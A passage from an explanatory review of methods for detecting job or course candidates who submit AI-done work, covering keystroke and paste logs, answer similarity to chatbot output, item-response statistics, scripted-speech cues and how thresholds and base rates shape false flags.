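Davalos and Zhang acknowledge that these figures are weak evidence of accuracy with real candidates, because the researchers built large pastes into the simulation and then detected them. Their results on ordinary AI help are more informative because they observed it directly. The classifier often confused sessions containing little or no AI text with sessions containing more, even though 93% of the AI-generated characters survived into the final documents. Pastes can therefore help to detect a candidate who submits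 a complete AI answer, but not one who accepts a sentence at a time.

A large paste can also be innocent, and how unusual it is depends on the course. Davalos and Zhang found a single insertion of more than 100 characters in only 0.2% of logs from a programming course before chatbots. But *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* reports that pastes made up 61.0% of all characters entered in another programming course in autumn 2024, before students were allowed to use AI. After the course permitted AI, the share rose only to 68.1%. The number of pastes stayed about the same, but the pasted blocks were larger.

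Some of the pasting in 2024 may have been unauthorised AI use, but an assessor who flagged every student who pasted more than half their code would have flagged a large part of that class.

Beal, Leung and colleagues (2025) work for zyBooks, which makes a tool that uses this 50% cut-off. They presented the tool to the American Society for Engineering Education (ASEE) in *Tapping into Student Behavior Insights to detect struggle in CS programming assignments*. It also flags students whose working time, submissions or test runs are far from the class average. A separate score for "abnormal development" is meant to detect retyped code, using pauses, the amount of typing in a straight line, and switches between writing new code and changing old code.

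In a Java course with 73 students, the tool flagged a student who seemed to be working honestly. On one exercise, this student spent 37 minutes, ran the code dozens of times and pasted only once, to move a line of their own program. The tool flagged them for spending too much time and for running and submitting the code too often. Beal and colleagues suspect that so many classmates were using outside solutions that careful work had become unusual. If they are right, comparing candidates with each other can fail when AI use is common, which is when an assessor most needs it. Comparing them with honest sessions from supervised testing is safer.

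The researchers' most persuasive case combined the log with the pasted text. One student repeatedly deleted the starter code and pasted in a complete program with detailed comments, then removed the comments before submitting. In one exercise, the student pasted the instructions into the program by mistake and immediately deleted them. Half of this student's 44 exercises took a minute or less. Together, these facts are hard to explain as independent work, though none of them would prove much alone.

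More than half the class, 39 students, worked on at least one exercise for a while and then pasted in code that seemed to come from outside. These attempts took 16 minutes on average, which is normal for exercises designed to take 15 to 30. Checking only total time would have missed these attempts, but the log recorded when the work changed. Beal and colleagues didn't confirm the source of the code or test the tool's accuracy, and they say the tool isn't a "plug-and-play" cheating detector.

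Provena, the recording tool in the course that Tran and colleagues studied, can mark each part of a program as typed, pasted, inserted by the editor or changed outside it. These marks give a reviewer something specific to check, but nobody had yet measured how accurately Provena detected cheating.

### Window changes and clicks

Multiple-choice questions and problems with numerical answers may produce almost no typing to analyse, which leaves only how the candidate used the page. Akçapınar (2025), in *Detecting AI-Assisted Cheating in Online Exams Through Behavior Analytics*, counted how often students selected text, right-clicked or moved to another window. Some AI browser extensions require the user to select text and right-click, and opening a chatbot elsewhere on the computer involves moving to another window.

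The 52 students took a programming examination in a supervised computer room. They had 90 seconds for each of 25 questions, in random order, and were instructed not to leave the examination page. An algorithm sorted the students into six groups by behaviour. Four of these groups, containing 17 students (33%), showed patterns that Akçapınar considered suspicious.

Those four groups had average scores between 57 and 83, compared with 41 for the 34 students who did none of these things. One other student selected a lot of text but did nothing else unusual, and scored 32. During the examination, Akçapınar had noticed that some students select text simply to keep their place while reading.

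The gap in scores makes AI use plausible, especially as the random order made it harder to copy from a neighbour. But nobody confirmed any cases, so the study can't provide a true positive or false positive rate.

A 2026 follow-up, *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics*, applied a new rule to the same students and examination. Akçapınar dropped text selection and counted the questions on which a student copied text, right-clicked or left the page. Students who did so on at least five questions were labelled "high-risk". The new rule labelled 23 students, or 44%, so the share of students considered suspicious rose by a third for the same behaviour.

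The new labels seem to reflect a real difference in behaviour. Twenty-five students had no such events and four had them on only one or two questions, while most of the others had them on more than half the examination. Thirteen of the 23 high-risk students scored 80 or above, and none of the other 29 did.

The follow-up then tried to predict the labels from students' activity on the course website during the first eight weeks. The best model was right for 73.1% of students, compared with 55.8% for calling everyone low-risk. The model was predicting a label based on clicks and had no information about behaviour in the examination, so the 73.1% is not an accuracy rate for detecting cheating. High-risk students had typically viewed fewer course pages and submitted fewer assignments. That might be a reason to offer them help, which is how Akçapınar intends the predictions to be used, but it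 isn't evidence that any of them cheated.

Window changes are weaker evidence in an asynchronous assessment. A candidate at home may leave the page to answer a message, open a calculator or look up a word, and the rules may allow all of these.

### What the log leaves out

Keystrokes show how text entered the answer box, but not who thought of it. For example, in one of the older datasets that Kundu and colleagues used, the people in the "copying" condition were retyping texts they had written themselves. An assessor would be wrong to treat a detector's correct finding of copying there as a sign of AI-done work.

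It is just as easy to mistake AI-done work for the candidate's own. If a chatbot finds the bug and the candidate explains it in their own words, the pauses, deletions and insertions come from real writing, and the log contains no trace of the part that AI did.

A baseline for each candidate would help only if people write in a consistent way. Babalola, Buddarapu and colleagues, in *Stability and Contextual Sensitivity of Keystroke Process Features*, tested whether people are consistent enough for this, using 8,576 pieces of classwork by 423 American pupils aged roughly 12 to 14. For each feature, they calculated an intraclass correlation:

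intraclass correlation = variation between pupils ÷ (variation between pupils + variation within each pupil's work)

A value of 0.6 means that 60% of the variation in a feature comes from lasting differences between pupils. A value near 0 means that knowing who wrote a piece barely helps to predict the feature. Most of the 41 features examined had values at or near 0. The main exceptions were measures of how quickly pupils typed within and between words. In three of the four groups of pupils, the average time between keystrokes within a word had values from 0.49 to 0.68.

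Measures of revision were among the least stable, although they are some of the best at separating composing from copying. The pupils' work ranged from class notes to arguments and lab reports, so adults whose tasks are more alike may be more consistent. Still, one earlier sample is a poor guide to how much a candidate normally revises.

Basic typing rhythm is much better at identifying who is typing than at detecting copy-typing. Niu and colleagues built a second system to find people who take the test for others. Using keystrokes and mouse movements, it recognised 89% of pairs of sessions by the same person at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 41% for copy-typing. It could help reveal that someone else did the task, but not that a candidate retyped an AI answer, because the same person is still typing.

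Typing patterns can also be misleading for whole groups of people. Condrey notes that people writing in a second language may pause before difficult words even when copying, which makes copying look more like composing. Motor impairments can make pauses longer and more irregular, and people who use dictation may produce no keystrokes at all while composing. Screen readers, braille displays and switch devices change the timing in other ways. Condrey also warns against applying English-based thresholds to other writing systems. Candidates can also imitate the rhythm of composing, so an ordinary-looking log isn't proof of honest work.

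Of the three running examples, only the debugging reply contains enough typing for most of these methods, and it is at the short end of the lengths researchers have tested.

The log does not record work done outside the platform. The course that used Provena dealt with this by making 10% of each homework grade depend on submitting a log, mainly to catch students who had worked in another editor or whose logs had failed to upload. A log needed only ten recorded events to qualify, so meeting the requirement showed that the recording worked, but not who had written the program.

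## Comparing answers across candidates and judging whether they were scripted

The ideas in a submission can sometimes show where they came from, which a keystroke log can't. If 40 applicants who have never met all warn a beginner about the same minor fault, using the same example, they probably share a source. An assessor can look for shared sources by comparing submissions with each other and with answers from AI models. This requires no record of typing, and it works for recorded lessons as well as written replies. But honest people doing the same task also give similar answers.

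### Why AI answers resemble each other

A language model picks its words partly at random, so two candidates who paste in the same task will rarely get identical text. They will often get the same ideas, though, because the same answers are the most probable ones each time. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured this by collecting 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the embeddings were, with identical answers scoring 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8.

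Answers from different models also resembled each other, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to advertise a phone case, a DeepSeek model and an OpenAI model both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data could be responsible, though companies don't publish enough about their data for anyone to check. Candidates who use different chatbots may therefore still submit similar answers.

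These scores are less alarming than they look, because any two answers to the same request share a topic, some vocabulary and often a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that even among pairs of AI answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. But neither study collected human answers to the same requests. An assessor who flagged every pair of candidates with a similarity above 0.8 might mostly be flagging people whose answers were similar only because they answered the same question.

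Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4% and a pickpocket in 16.4%, with some answers offering several metaphors. Many people would compare time to a river unaided, so that answer is weak evidence of AI use. The pickpocket is less common in the AI answers but could be much better evidence if few people think of it. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so other tasks may not have an answer as dominant as the river.

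### How much AI help narrows a group's answers

Candidates who use AI may edit its answers or add to them, so their work should vary more than the models' own output, but it can still vary less than unaided work. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises the early experiments. In one, Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays by different people became more alike when they wrote with a model trained to follow instructions. In another, Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more similar. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that most of this research left the person in charge of the writing and used AI for suggestions. The effect could be larger when AI does the whole task.

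*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to that. GPT-5-mini revised each of 1,375 student essays in three ways: with a vague request to improve it, with instructions to strengthen the argument, and with permission to rewrite it freely. GPT-5 then scored every version on several structural features. The table shows how the variance (spread) of the scores changed from the original essays.

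| Feature | Vague request | Strengthen the argument | Rewrite freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between ideas | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Range of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

AI made the essays more alike in some ways and less alike in others, and the wording of the request could reverse the effect. An assessor therefore can't assume that AI use will make answers more alike overall. The experiment also left out the students, who might have rejected some of the changes, and it used one OpenAI model to score another's output.

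Good organisation is also a bad reason to suspect a candidate. In the first row, where the request was vague, AI brought nearly all the essays up to about the same good standard. The third with the weakest links rose from an average of 2.09 to 4.07 on a five-point scale, while the strongest third rose from 3.49 to 4.12. A candidate who organises their ideas well without AI will therefore produce an essay more like these than like the average honest candidate's.

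The content of the answers is more promising. Inoshita and colleagues summarise a 2025 study of 2,200 college admissions essays, in which each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. But simple measures of style may miss AI use. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which students with access to AI submitted essays containing much more AI-generated text, yet the essays' length, readability and variety of vocabulary barely changed.

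### Comparing each submission with AI and human answers

To use content as evidence, an assessor needs to know how often an idea appears in AI answers and in honest ones. AI answers are easy to collect. *Assessment Design in the GenAI Era* (2026) describes a university teaching team that routinely ran draft exam questions through AI tools and stored the answers. The team wanted to find questions that were too generic, but the stored answers could also serve as a comparison set.

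1. Give several current models the exact task that candidates receive, and save at least 100 answers. Outputs from an earlier check of whether AI can pass the task will do, if the models are still current.
2. Collect human answers from before ChatGPT or from supervised sittings. The writers should have training similar to the candidates'.
3. Using half of each set, list specific features that seem more common in one than the other. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) names claims, themes, examples and phrasing as places where essays can converge. For a debugging reply, diagnoses and mistakes are also useful.
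4. Have someone count these features in the other half, without knowing which answers came from AI.
5. Check the candidates' submissions for the listed features only.

The assessor splits the sets because a feature chosen for looking unusual will tend to look less unusual in fresh answers.

Suppose the beginner's program in the debugging task should add up numbers until the user types 0, but it reads only the first number, so the loop never ends. Most replies point this out, and some also warn that the program will crash if the user types a word. The counts below are invented.

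| Diagnosis | AI answers | Earlier human answers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop never reads another number | 90% | 80% | 1.1 |
| The program crashes if the user types a word | 60% | 3% | 20 |

The likelihood ratio is the share of AI answers with a feature divided by the share of human answers with it. The second diagnosis is 20 times as common in AI answers, so finding it multiplies the odds of AI use by 20. The first diagnosis appears in more AI answers than the second, but it is almost as common in human answers, so it is very weak evidence of AI use. An assessor who looked only at what chatbots tend to write would wrongly treat the first as the stronger sign.

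A ratio of 20 to 1 doesn't mean that the candidate has a 95% chance of having used AI. That chance also depends on the base rate:

odds after seeing the feature = odds before × likelihood ratio

If 50 of 1,000 applicants submit AI-done work, about 30 of them will mention the crash, and so will about 28 of the 950 honest applicants. The chance that an applicant who mentions it used AI is only 51%. That chance rises to 83% if 20% of applicants submit AI-done work, and to 93% if 40% do.

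**Small samples.** The human figure is the weak point because a feature is good evidence only if it is rare among honest people, and the frequency of a rare feature is hard to estimate from a small sample. If 3 of 100 earlier answers contained the crash warning, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%. That uncertainty alone would put the ratio between about 7 and 97.

**Overlapping features.** Multiplying the ratios for two features is valid only if the features occur independently within each set of answers. They may not, since a model that warns about words may usually suggest a particular fix as well. If each feature has a ratio of 20, multiplying gives 400 to 1. But if 55% of AI answers and 2% of human answers contain both features, the ratio for the pair is only 27.5. Counting how often the features occur together is therefore safer than multiplying.

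A suspicious reviewer who searches for matches without a fixed list of features can nearly always find one. If the reviewer checks for 50 independent features that each appear in 3% of human answers, 78% of human answers will contain at least one.

The comparison sets also go out of date. New models give different answers, and honest candidates may now explain code the way chatbots do because they learned programming with one. Human answers from 2021 would make that habit look rarer than it is. The ratio of 20 assumes that the candidate submitted something close to the model's answer. Someone who edits that answer may remove the warning, so its absence is only weak evidence of honest work.

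The most useful features are possible but odd. For example, *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) reports that many students in a Brown University take-home exam gave the same convoluted proof as ChatGPT.

### Textbooks, coaching and collusion

Two candidates can share an odd feature without either having used AI. They may have learned from the same textbook, which the model may also have trained on. If a popular introduction to programming explains loops with a washing machine, that example will appear in both human and AI answers. The method above allows for this only if the earlier human answers came from people who had used that book. An employer who compares applicants from one university with answers from another could easily mistake an example the applicants learned from a lecturer for one written by a chatbot.

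Coaching and collusion produce stronger matches, often in the exact wording. *AutoSSD* (Fauss, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system ETS built to find candidates who recite shared scripts in its spoken English tests. The software transcribes every recording, removes common words such as "the" and "is", and compares each answer with every other answer and with the question. One of its measures looks for shared three-word sequences. The software then groups matching answers into clusters, so reviewers can see how a template has spread, and shows each pair side by side with the matching parts highlighted. A person reviews every flagged pair before anyone decides what to do about the scores.

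Human review matters because the software compares so many answers. A test with 10,000 candidates has about 50 million pairs of answers to each question, so even if only one honest pair in a million looked suspiciously similar, the software would flag about 50 honest pairs per question. When two answers match, Fauss and colleagues think the candidates are more likely to have used the same template than to have copied one another. The system used older ideas and ran on TOEFL tests from November 2022 to March 2023, which shows that this kind of comparison is practical on a large scale. Fauss and colleagues say they didn't design the work as a rigorous study, and they withhold some details to protect the test.

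Shared scripts seem to be rare in recorded job interviews. *Do Cheaters Prosper?* (Papa and Cornell) reports that HireVue, which sells interview software, compared 1,000 transcribed answers in early 2024 and flagged under 1% as nearly identical. The software looked for the longest series of words that two answers shared in the same order, even with other words in between. One matching pair described a sales job in which customers complained, swore or hung up. Similar checks flagged under 1% of 2,100 candidates in Britain, under 2% of 3,000 in China and none of 4,500 in Japan.

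HireVue has a commercial interest in reassuring its customers, and even if the figures are right, they don't show that AI use was rare. Two candidates using the same chatbot can make the same points in different words, and a comparison based on word order would often miss that.

For the problem set, the best evidence that candidates shared a source is that they made the same mistake. Matching right answers mean little because each problem has only one right answer. Testing companies have long used statistics to find pairs of people with unusually similar patterns of right and wrong answers, as Alpine Testing explains. With ten problems, though, many honest pairs will match by chance, and some wrong answers are common because a particular mistake is easy to make on that problem.

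### ChatGPT's pattern in chemistry exams

In 2024, Ben Sorenson and Ken Hanson of Florida State University showed that early ChatGPT's answers could be distinguished from students' even in a multiple-choice test, where an answer is just a letter. *Identifying Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Use on Multiple-Choice, General Chemistry Exams* used students' answers from five semesters and ChatGPT's answers to nearly 1,000 questions. ChatGPT's total scores looked like a student's. But students who can answer hard questions usually get the easy ones right too, while ChatGPT sometimes got hard questions right and easy ones wrong, as Harris (2024) explains in *Statistical analysis can detect when ChatGPT is used to cheat*.

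The method uses the Rasch model, which predicts the chance of a correct answer from a person's ability and a question's difficulty, both measured on the same scale:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A student with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance of getting an easy question with a difficulty of −1 right, and a 27% chance on a hard one with a difficulty of 2. A statistic called outfit measures how surprising a student's results are. For each question, it takes the gap between the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and the predicted chance, squares it, and divides by the chance of being right times the chance of being wrong. Outfit is the average of these values over all questions, and should be about 1. For this student, the value is 0.14 for getting the easy question right, 7.4 for getting it wrong, and 2.7 for getting the hard question right. Someone who misses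 easy questions and solves hard ones therefore has a high outfit.

Outfit alone didn't separate ChatGPT clearly enough from human test-takers. Sorenson and Hanson got much better results after they fixed the ability scale using questions with high success rates and refitted the model. With the threshold low enough to catch every ChatGPT attempt, the false positive rate was below 10% on most of the 20 exams, and the AUROC was above 0.9 on nearly all of them.

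Hanson described the false positive rate to Harris as "almost zero", but the published abstract doesn't support that as a general description. A rate of 9% would still be below 10%, and would flag 18 of 200 honest students. The method also had to recognise whole exams that ChatGPT had answered alone, which is easier than recognising a student who looked up six questions.

Later work has narrowed the result further. In *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, Strugatski and Alexandron (2024) note that the original study tested only ChatGPT 3.5. They tried related statistics on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a school chemistry test and the quantitative part of a university entrance exam. Each chatbot took each test 20 times. The simplest statistic counts the pairs of questions in which a test-taker got the easier one wrong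 and the harder one right.

When chatbots made up 5% of the test takers, their patterns differed clearly from the students'. At 25%, most of the differences were no longer statistically significant. One reason is that, as in other comparisons between candidates, a pattern shared by a quarter of the group is no longer unusual. Questions that chatbots get wrong also start to look hard, which affects the difficulty estimates. Part of the change may come from the smaller sample, since the researchers raised the AI share by cutting the number of students from 380 to 60.

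Strugatski and Alexandron add that learning disabilities can produce unusual patterns. They also say that these statistics generally need at least 20 questions, so a set of ten word problems is too short.

Unusual answer patterns become less useful as models improve, because a candidate with a perfect score can't have missed an easy question and solved a harder one. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, repeated the tests with newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which scored very highly. When the researchers combined old and new models, some differences from students remained. On one chemistry question, 97% of students and 67% of chatbots answered correctly, while on another, 37% of students and 80% of chatbots did. The chatbots did relatively badly on diagrams, subtle wording and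 long calculations.

Zeinfeld and colleagues use these differences to help people design questions, which is a better use than accusing candidates. Models have improved since then, so some of the differences may already have disappeared.

### How reading aloud differs from speaking freely

In the teaching demo, reviewers can hear and see the candidate as well as judge the content. They often feel that they can hear a script, and reading does differ measurably from speaking freely. People who speak without a text pause to plan, say "um", repeat words and restart sentences. They also vary their rhythm and speed in other ways. *Classification of Spontaneous and Scripted Speech for Multilingual Audio* (2024) reports that no single feature predicts much by itself, though the pattern of speech and silence is among the more useful ones. *Evaluating Pre-trained Speech Encoders for Spontaneous Speech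 Detection* (2026), citing earlier research, reports that pitch range is unreliable because it varies so much between speakers.

Software that combines these features mistakes spontaneous speech for read speech more often than the reverse. One earlier classifier recognised 93.7% of read segments but only 69.5% of spontaneous ones, possibly because spontaneous speech varies much more between people, so no single description fits it well. If the classifier had the same error rate on whole demos, it would wrongly flag about 30 of every 100 candidates who had spoken freely.

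Missing "ums" are especially weak evidence of a script. *Using Prosody to Predict Syntactic Structure* (2026) analysed a collection of recorded conversations in which only 19.8% of sentences contained a filler such as "um" or an immediately repeated word. If these occurred independently, about 11% of ten-sentence passages would contain none. Some people are much more fluent than others, so the share would be higher among the good speakers that a programme hiring teaching assistants wants.

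An assessor also shouldn't count fillers from an automatic transcript, because most transcription software removes them. Their absence may reflect the software rather than the speaker. *Affective Marker Fusion with ASR-Erased Time for Behavioural Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) used Whisper, a widely used transcription system, to transcribe a set of videos and found a filler in only 7% of the transcripts, although the pauses still showed as gaps in the timestamps. Fauss and colleagues saw a similar loss with general transcription services, but not with ETS's own speech-scoring software, which keeps fillers and broken-off words.

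A candidate reading from a screen may look at one spot beside the camera and move their eyes steadily from side to side. But a candidate teaching a loop also looks at the whiteboard, their notes, the example code and their own image on the screen. Someone with two monitors may face away from the camera throughout. If the rules allow notes, looking at them is not evidence of cheating.

### How well people judge recordings

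Vendors and recruiters are more confident than this research justifies. Papa and Cornell claim that a human reviewer can sense when a candidate is reading a chatbot's answer, and that such answers contain more formal words and fewer fillers. They offer no test results, only a comparison to noticing that someone is reading from a teleprompter. In Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026), the recruiter Chris Morrow says that people using AI in live interviews pause before answering and use stock phrases such as "That's a good question". Both descriptions could be accurate, since reading a finished script differs from waiting for a model to respond. Together, however, they would make both smooth and hesitant answers suspicious.

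Morrow's delay is also of little use in an asynchronous assessment, because the candidate can finish preparing before pressing record.

The closest experimental evidence comes from *Comparing job applicant deception in asynchronous vs synchronous video interviews* (2025), a field study of 144 interviewee-interviewer pairs. It compared the exaggeration and invention that interviewees admitted to with what interviewers perceived. Interviewers had difficulty detecting deception in both live and recorded interviews, except for extensive faking in recorded ones. Interviewees also reported less deception in recorded interviews than in live ones, so the absence of an interviewer doesn't necessarily make people less honest.

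Someone reading out an AI-written lesson may leave audible signs that someone inventing a past achievement doesn't, but the study is still a good reason to distrust a reviewer's general sense that a candidate seems dishonest. An assessor could test their own reviewers by recording volunteers who each teach three topics, one without a script, one from their own script and one from an AI-written script. If reviewers can tell unscripted speech from reading but can't tell the two scripts apart, they are only detecting reading.

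### Preparation, retakes and the source of a script

Delivery also depends on how the assessor sets up the recording. Orji (2025), in *How asynchronous video interview design features influence interviewees’ experience*, ran four studies of these choices. Candidates performed better with a three-minute limit per answer than with one minute or five. With long limits, they often kept talking after signalling that they were finished, and the added part differed in fluency from the rest and lowered their ratings. Leftover time can therefore produce a change in fluency that a reviewer might mistake for the end of a script.

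Preparation time didn't improve performance in Orji's experiment, though it did affect how well interview scores predicted some aspects of later work. Asking people to describe their best performance helped them more. Rehearsal could still affect a demo, because candidates have several days to plan a lesson rather than a few minutes to prepare for an interview question.

Retakes can make speech seem more fluent even if practice doesn't help. If 11% of ten-sentence passages contain no fillers or repetitions, a candidate who records five independent versions has a 44% chance of getting at least one clean recording, which they will probably upload. An assessor who allows unlimited retakes is selecting for polished recordings, so they can't treat polish as suspicious.

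Giving candidates little preparation time and no retakes has drawbacks too. HireVue offers this mode to prevent cheating, but Papa and Cornell recommend it only after careful thought. They cite research in which time limits made candidates more likely to misrepresent their abilities, and warn that the mode can't meet web accessibility standards. Assessors should probably take this caution seriously, since it comes from the company that offers the feature.

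Evidence that a candidate used a script does not show who wrote it. A reviewer who flags scripted delivery will catch an applicant who wrote every word of a lesson, rehearsed it many times and delivered it stiffly, but will miss one who took the whole explanation from a chatbot, learned the main points and talked about them naturally. Nervous speakers and people teaching in a second language have particular reasons to write out what they plan to say.

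If natural delivery matters for the job, the assessor can include it in the marking scheme and mark down a wooden demo, whether or not AI wrote it. If the assessor wants to know where the lesson came from, its content is a better guide than its delivery. The assessor can ask several models for a three-minute lesson on while loops, collect lessons that people gave before ChatGPT, and compare the analogies, examples and order of topics in the same way as the debugging diagnoses. A match on an unusual analogy could justify asking the candidate about it live, however fluent the demo was.

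## Turning signals into flags: thresholds and error rates

Response times, keystroke scores and counts of odd features become flags only when somebody chooses a threshold. Requiring stronger evidence for a flag means fewer honest candidates are flagged but more AI-done work is missed. Unless the detector perfectly separates honest work from AI-done work, every threshold results in at least one of these errors.

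### What a threshold trades

Suppose 200 of 1,000 candidates submit AI-done work, and a detector's scores for honest and AI-done work follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.95. The table shows four possible thresholds.

| False positive rate | AI-done work flagged | AI-done work missed | Honest work flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 44 | 156 | 1 |
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 8 |
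| 5% | 150 | 50 | 40 |
| 10% | 170 | 30 | 80 |

The AUROC is the same in every row. Loosening the threshold from 5% to 10% catches 20 more cases of AI-done work and flags 40 more honest candidates, so two-thirds of the extra flags are wrong. An assessor who looks only at the overall figure won't notice this, because 68% of all the flags at the 10% setting are right.

A flag is also weaker evidence than average when the score is only just above the threshold. At the 1% setting, 93% of all flagged candidates submitted AI-done work, but the chance is 79% for a candidate who only just crosses the threshold. The overall figure is higher because it includes candidates with far more extreme scores.

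The right threshold depends on how bad each error is. If flagging an honest candidate is four times as bad as missing a case of AI-done work, the assessor should flag only candidates who are at least 80% likely to have submitted AI-done work. In this example, that is close to the 1% setting. If a flag leads only to a short, friendly conversation, a false flag does less harm, so the threshold can be looser.

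AUROC isn't enough to judge a detector by, because it averages over every threshold, including many that no assessor would use. Niu and colleagues report results for two methods in their second system, which checks whether the same person took two tests. A neural network that used only mouse movements had an AUROC of 0.94, while an older statistical comparison of keystrokes had 0.86. At a 1% false positive rate, however, the network recognised 40% of the matching pairs and the older method recognised 69%, which made the older method much better for anyone who needs few false flags. It seems to have identified many pairs with near certainty and done little better than chance on the rest.

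The same threshold can produce very different error rates in different detectors, so a score of 0.6 from an unfamiliar detector doesn't mean a 60% chance of AI use. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces figures from an earlier benchmark in which the text detector GLTR flagged 99% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5, 21% at 0.75, and 0.05% at 0.95. Another detector, Binoculars, flagged almost none at any of these thresholds.

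A safer method is to run the detector on honest sessions and find the score that only 1% of them exceed. This takes a lot of sessions. With 1,000, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, and the true false positive rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.7%. With 100, the threshold depends on a single session, and the true rate could be as high as 3%. With only 30, an assessor can't set a 1% threshold this way.

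### What the error rates mean for 1,000 candidates

Duolingo's copy-typing detector caught 41% of known cases at a 1% false positive rate. The table applies those rates to 1,000 candidates.

| Base rate | AI-done work flagged | AI-done work missed | Honest work flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 164 | 236 | 6 | 96% |
| 20% | 82 | 118 | 8 | 91% |
| 5% | 21 | 29 | 10 | 68% |
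| 2% | 8 | 12 | 10 | 46% |

At a 20% base rate, the detector flags 41% of 200 AI-done submissions and 1% of 800 honest ones, so 82 of its 90 flags are right. At a 2% base rate, with the same detection rates, fewer than half of its flags are right. Half are right at a base rate of about 2.4%.

The absence of a flag is weak evidence of honesty. At the 20% base rate, 118 of the 910 unflagged candidates submitted AI-done work, so a clean result lowers the chance of AI-done work only from 20% to 13%.

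These rates come from a short supervised writing test and may not hold for take-home work, where offline drafting and interruptions are more common. If the false positive rate rose to 5% and the true positive rate stayed at 41%, only 67% of flags would be correct at a 20% base rate, and 14% at a 2% base rate.

The share of AI-done work in some asynchronous tasks may be far higher than in any row of the table. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) analysed 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Since 2023, applicants have had to sign a statement that they didn't use generative AI. In 2025, 56% of applicants had at least one essay that GPTZero, a commercial text detector, classified with high confidence as mainly AI-written.

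This figure is much more informative than Fabric's 38.5% for job interviews, because Isley and colleagues measured false positives. They ran the same detector on essays from the three years before ChatGPT could have had much effect, and it flagged an average of 0.8% of applicants. If that rate still holds, false flags account for less than one percentage point of the 56%, so at least 55% of applicants submitted an essay that AI had mainly written or rewritten. Honest applicants may have picked up chatbot phrasing since then, which would raise the false positive rate, but it would have to rise enormously to change the conclusion. The study covers a single programme, and essays are easier to hand to AI than a recorded lesson.

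A detector's true positive rate can also fall while honest candidates' behaviour stays the same. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, trained text detectors on scientific abstracts that AI models had rewritten, and set every threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained only on rewrites by a company's earlier models could usually still detect rewrites by its next one. They caught 99% of rewrites by Meta's Llama 4, but only 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, the next Meta model in the study.

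With 1,000 candidates and a 20% base rate, a drop like that would cut the number of correct flags from 198 to 8. The 8 false flags would remain, so half of the flags would be wrong. The assessor would see only fewer flags and might conclude that a warning had worked. Copy-typing detectors should depend less on which model wrote the text, since they measure how someone types it, but an assessor still needs to retest them when candidates' tools change.

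### Combining signals

A flag from Duolingo's detector has a likelihood ratio of 41 (41% divided by 1%). As with features of an answer, an assessor can multiply this ratio by another signal's only if the two signals are independent within each group. Many behavioural signals are not independent, because they share a cause. The following figures are invented.

| Signal | AI-done work | Honest work | Likelihood ratio |
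|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast answer | 30% | 3% | 10 |
| Large paste | 40% | 4% | 10 |
| Both | 24% | 2% | 12 |

Multiplying the two signals' separate likelihood ratios gives 100, but counting how often the signals occur together gives a ratio of only 12. At a 5% base rate, using 100 instead of 12 would raise the estimated chance of AI use from 39% to 84%.

Multiplying the ratios for pasting and short response time would overstate the evidence, because pasting makes people fast whoever wrote the text. An experienced tutor who pastes an explanation saved from an earlier course will finish quickly for the same reason as a candidate who pastes a chatbot's reply. Once the assessor knows about the paste, the short response time adds very little evidence of AI use.

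With enough sessions of known origin, a statistical model can estimate how much each signal adds to the others. Niu and colleagues used this approach to recognise when the same person had taken two tests. At a 1% false positive rate, their system recognised 73% of matching pairs from keystrokes alone and 89% from keystrokes and mouse movements together.

Few assessors have that many known cases. A simpler rule is to use one signal per cause, then look for evidence of a different kind. In the debugging task, a large paste and an unnecessary warning about typing a word instead of a number make a better pair than a large paste and a fast answer. A tutor who pastes in their own saved explanation has no particular reason to include that warning.

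Ordinary results are also evidence. If the copy-typing detector doesn't flag a candidate, the likelihood ratio is 59% divided by 99%, or 0.6, which lowers the odds of AI use. Suppose a candidate has one suspicious signal with a ratio of 10 and three ordinary results with ratios of 0.6. If all four are independent, the combined ratio is only 2.2. An assessor who multiplies only the ratios for suspicious signals will overstate the case against almost every candidate.

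### Repeated checks

Using more detectors increases the chance of falsely flagging an honest candidate, and so does searching many answers or features for one suspicious result. Ten independent checks, each with a 1% false positive rate, flag 9.6% of honest candidates at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Among 800 honest candidates, that is about 77 people, compared with 8 for a single check.

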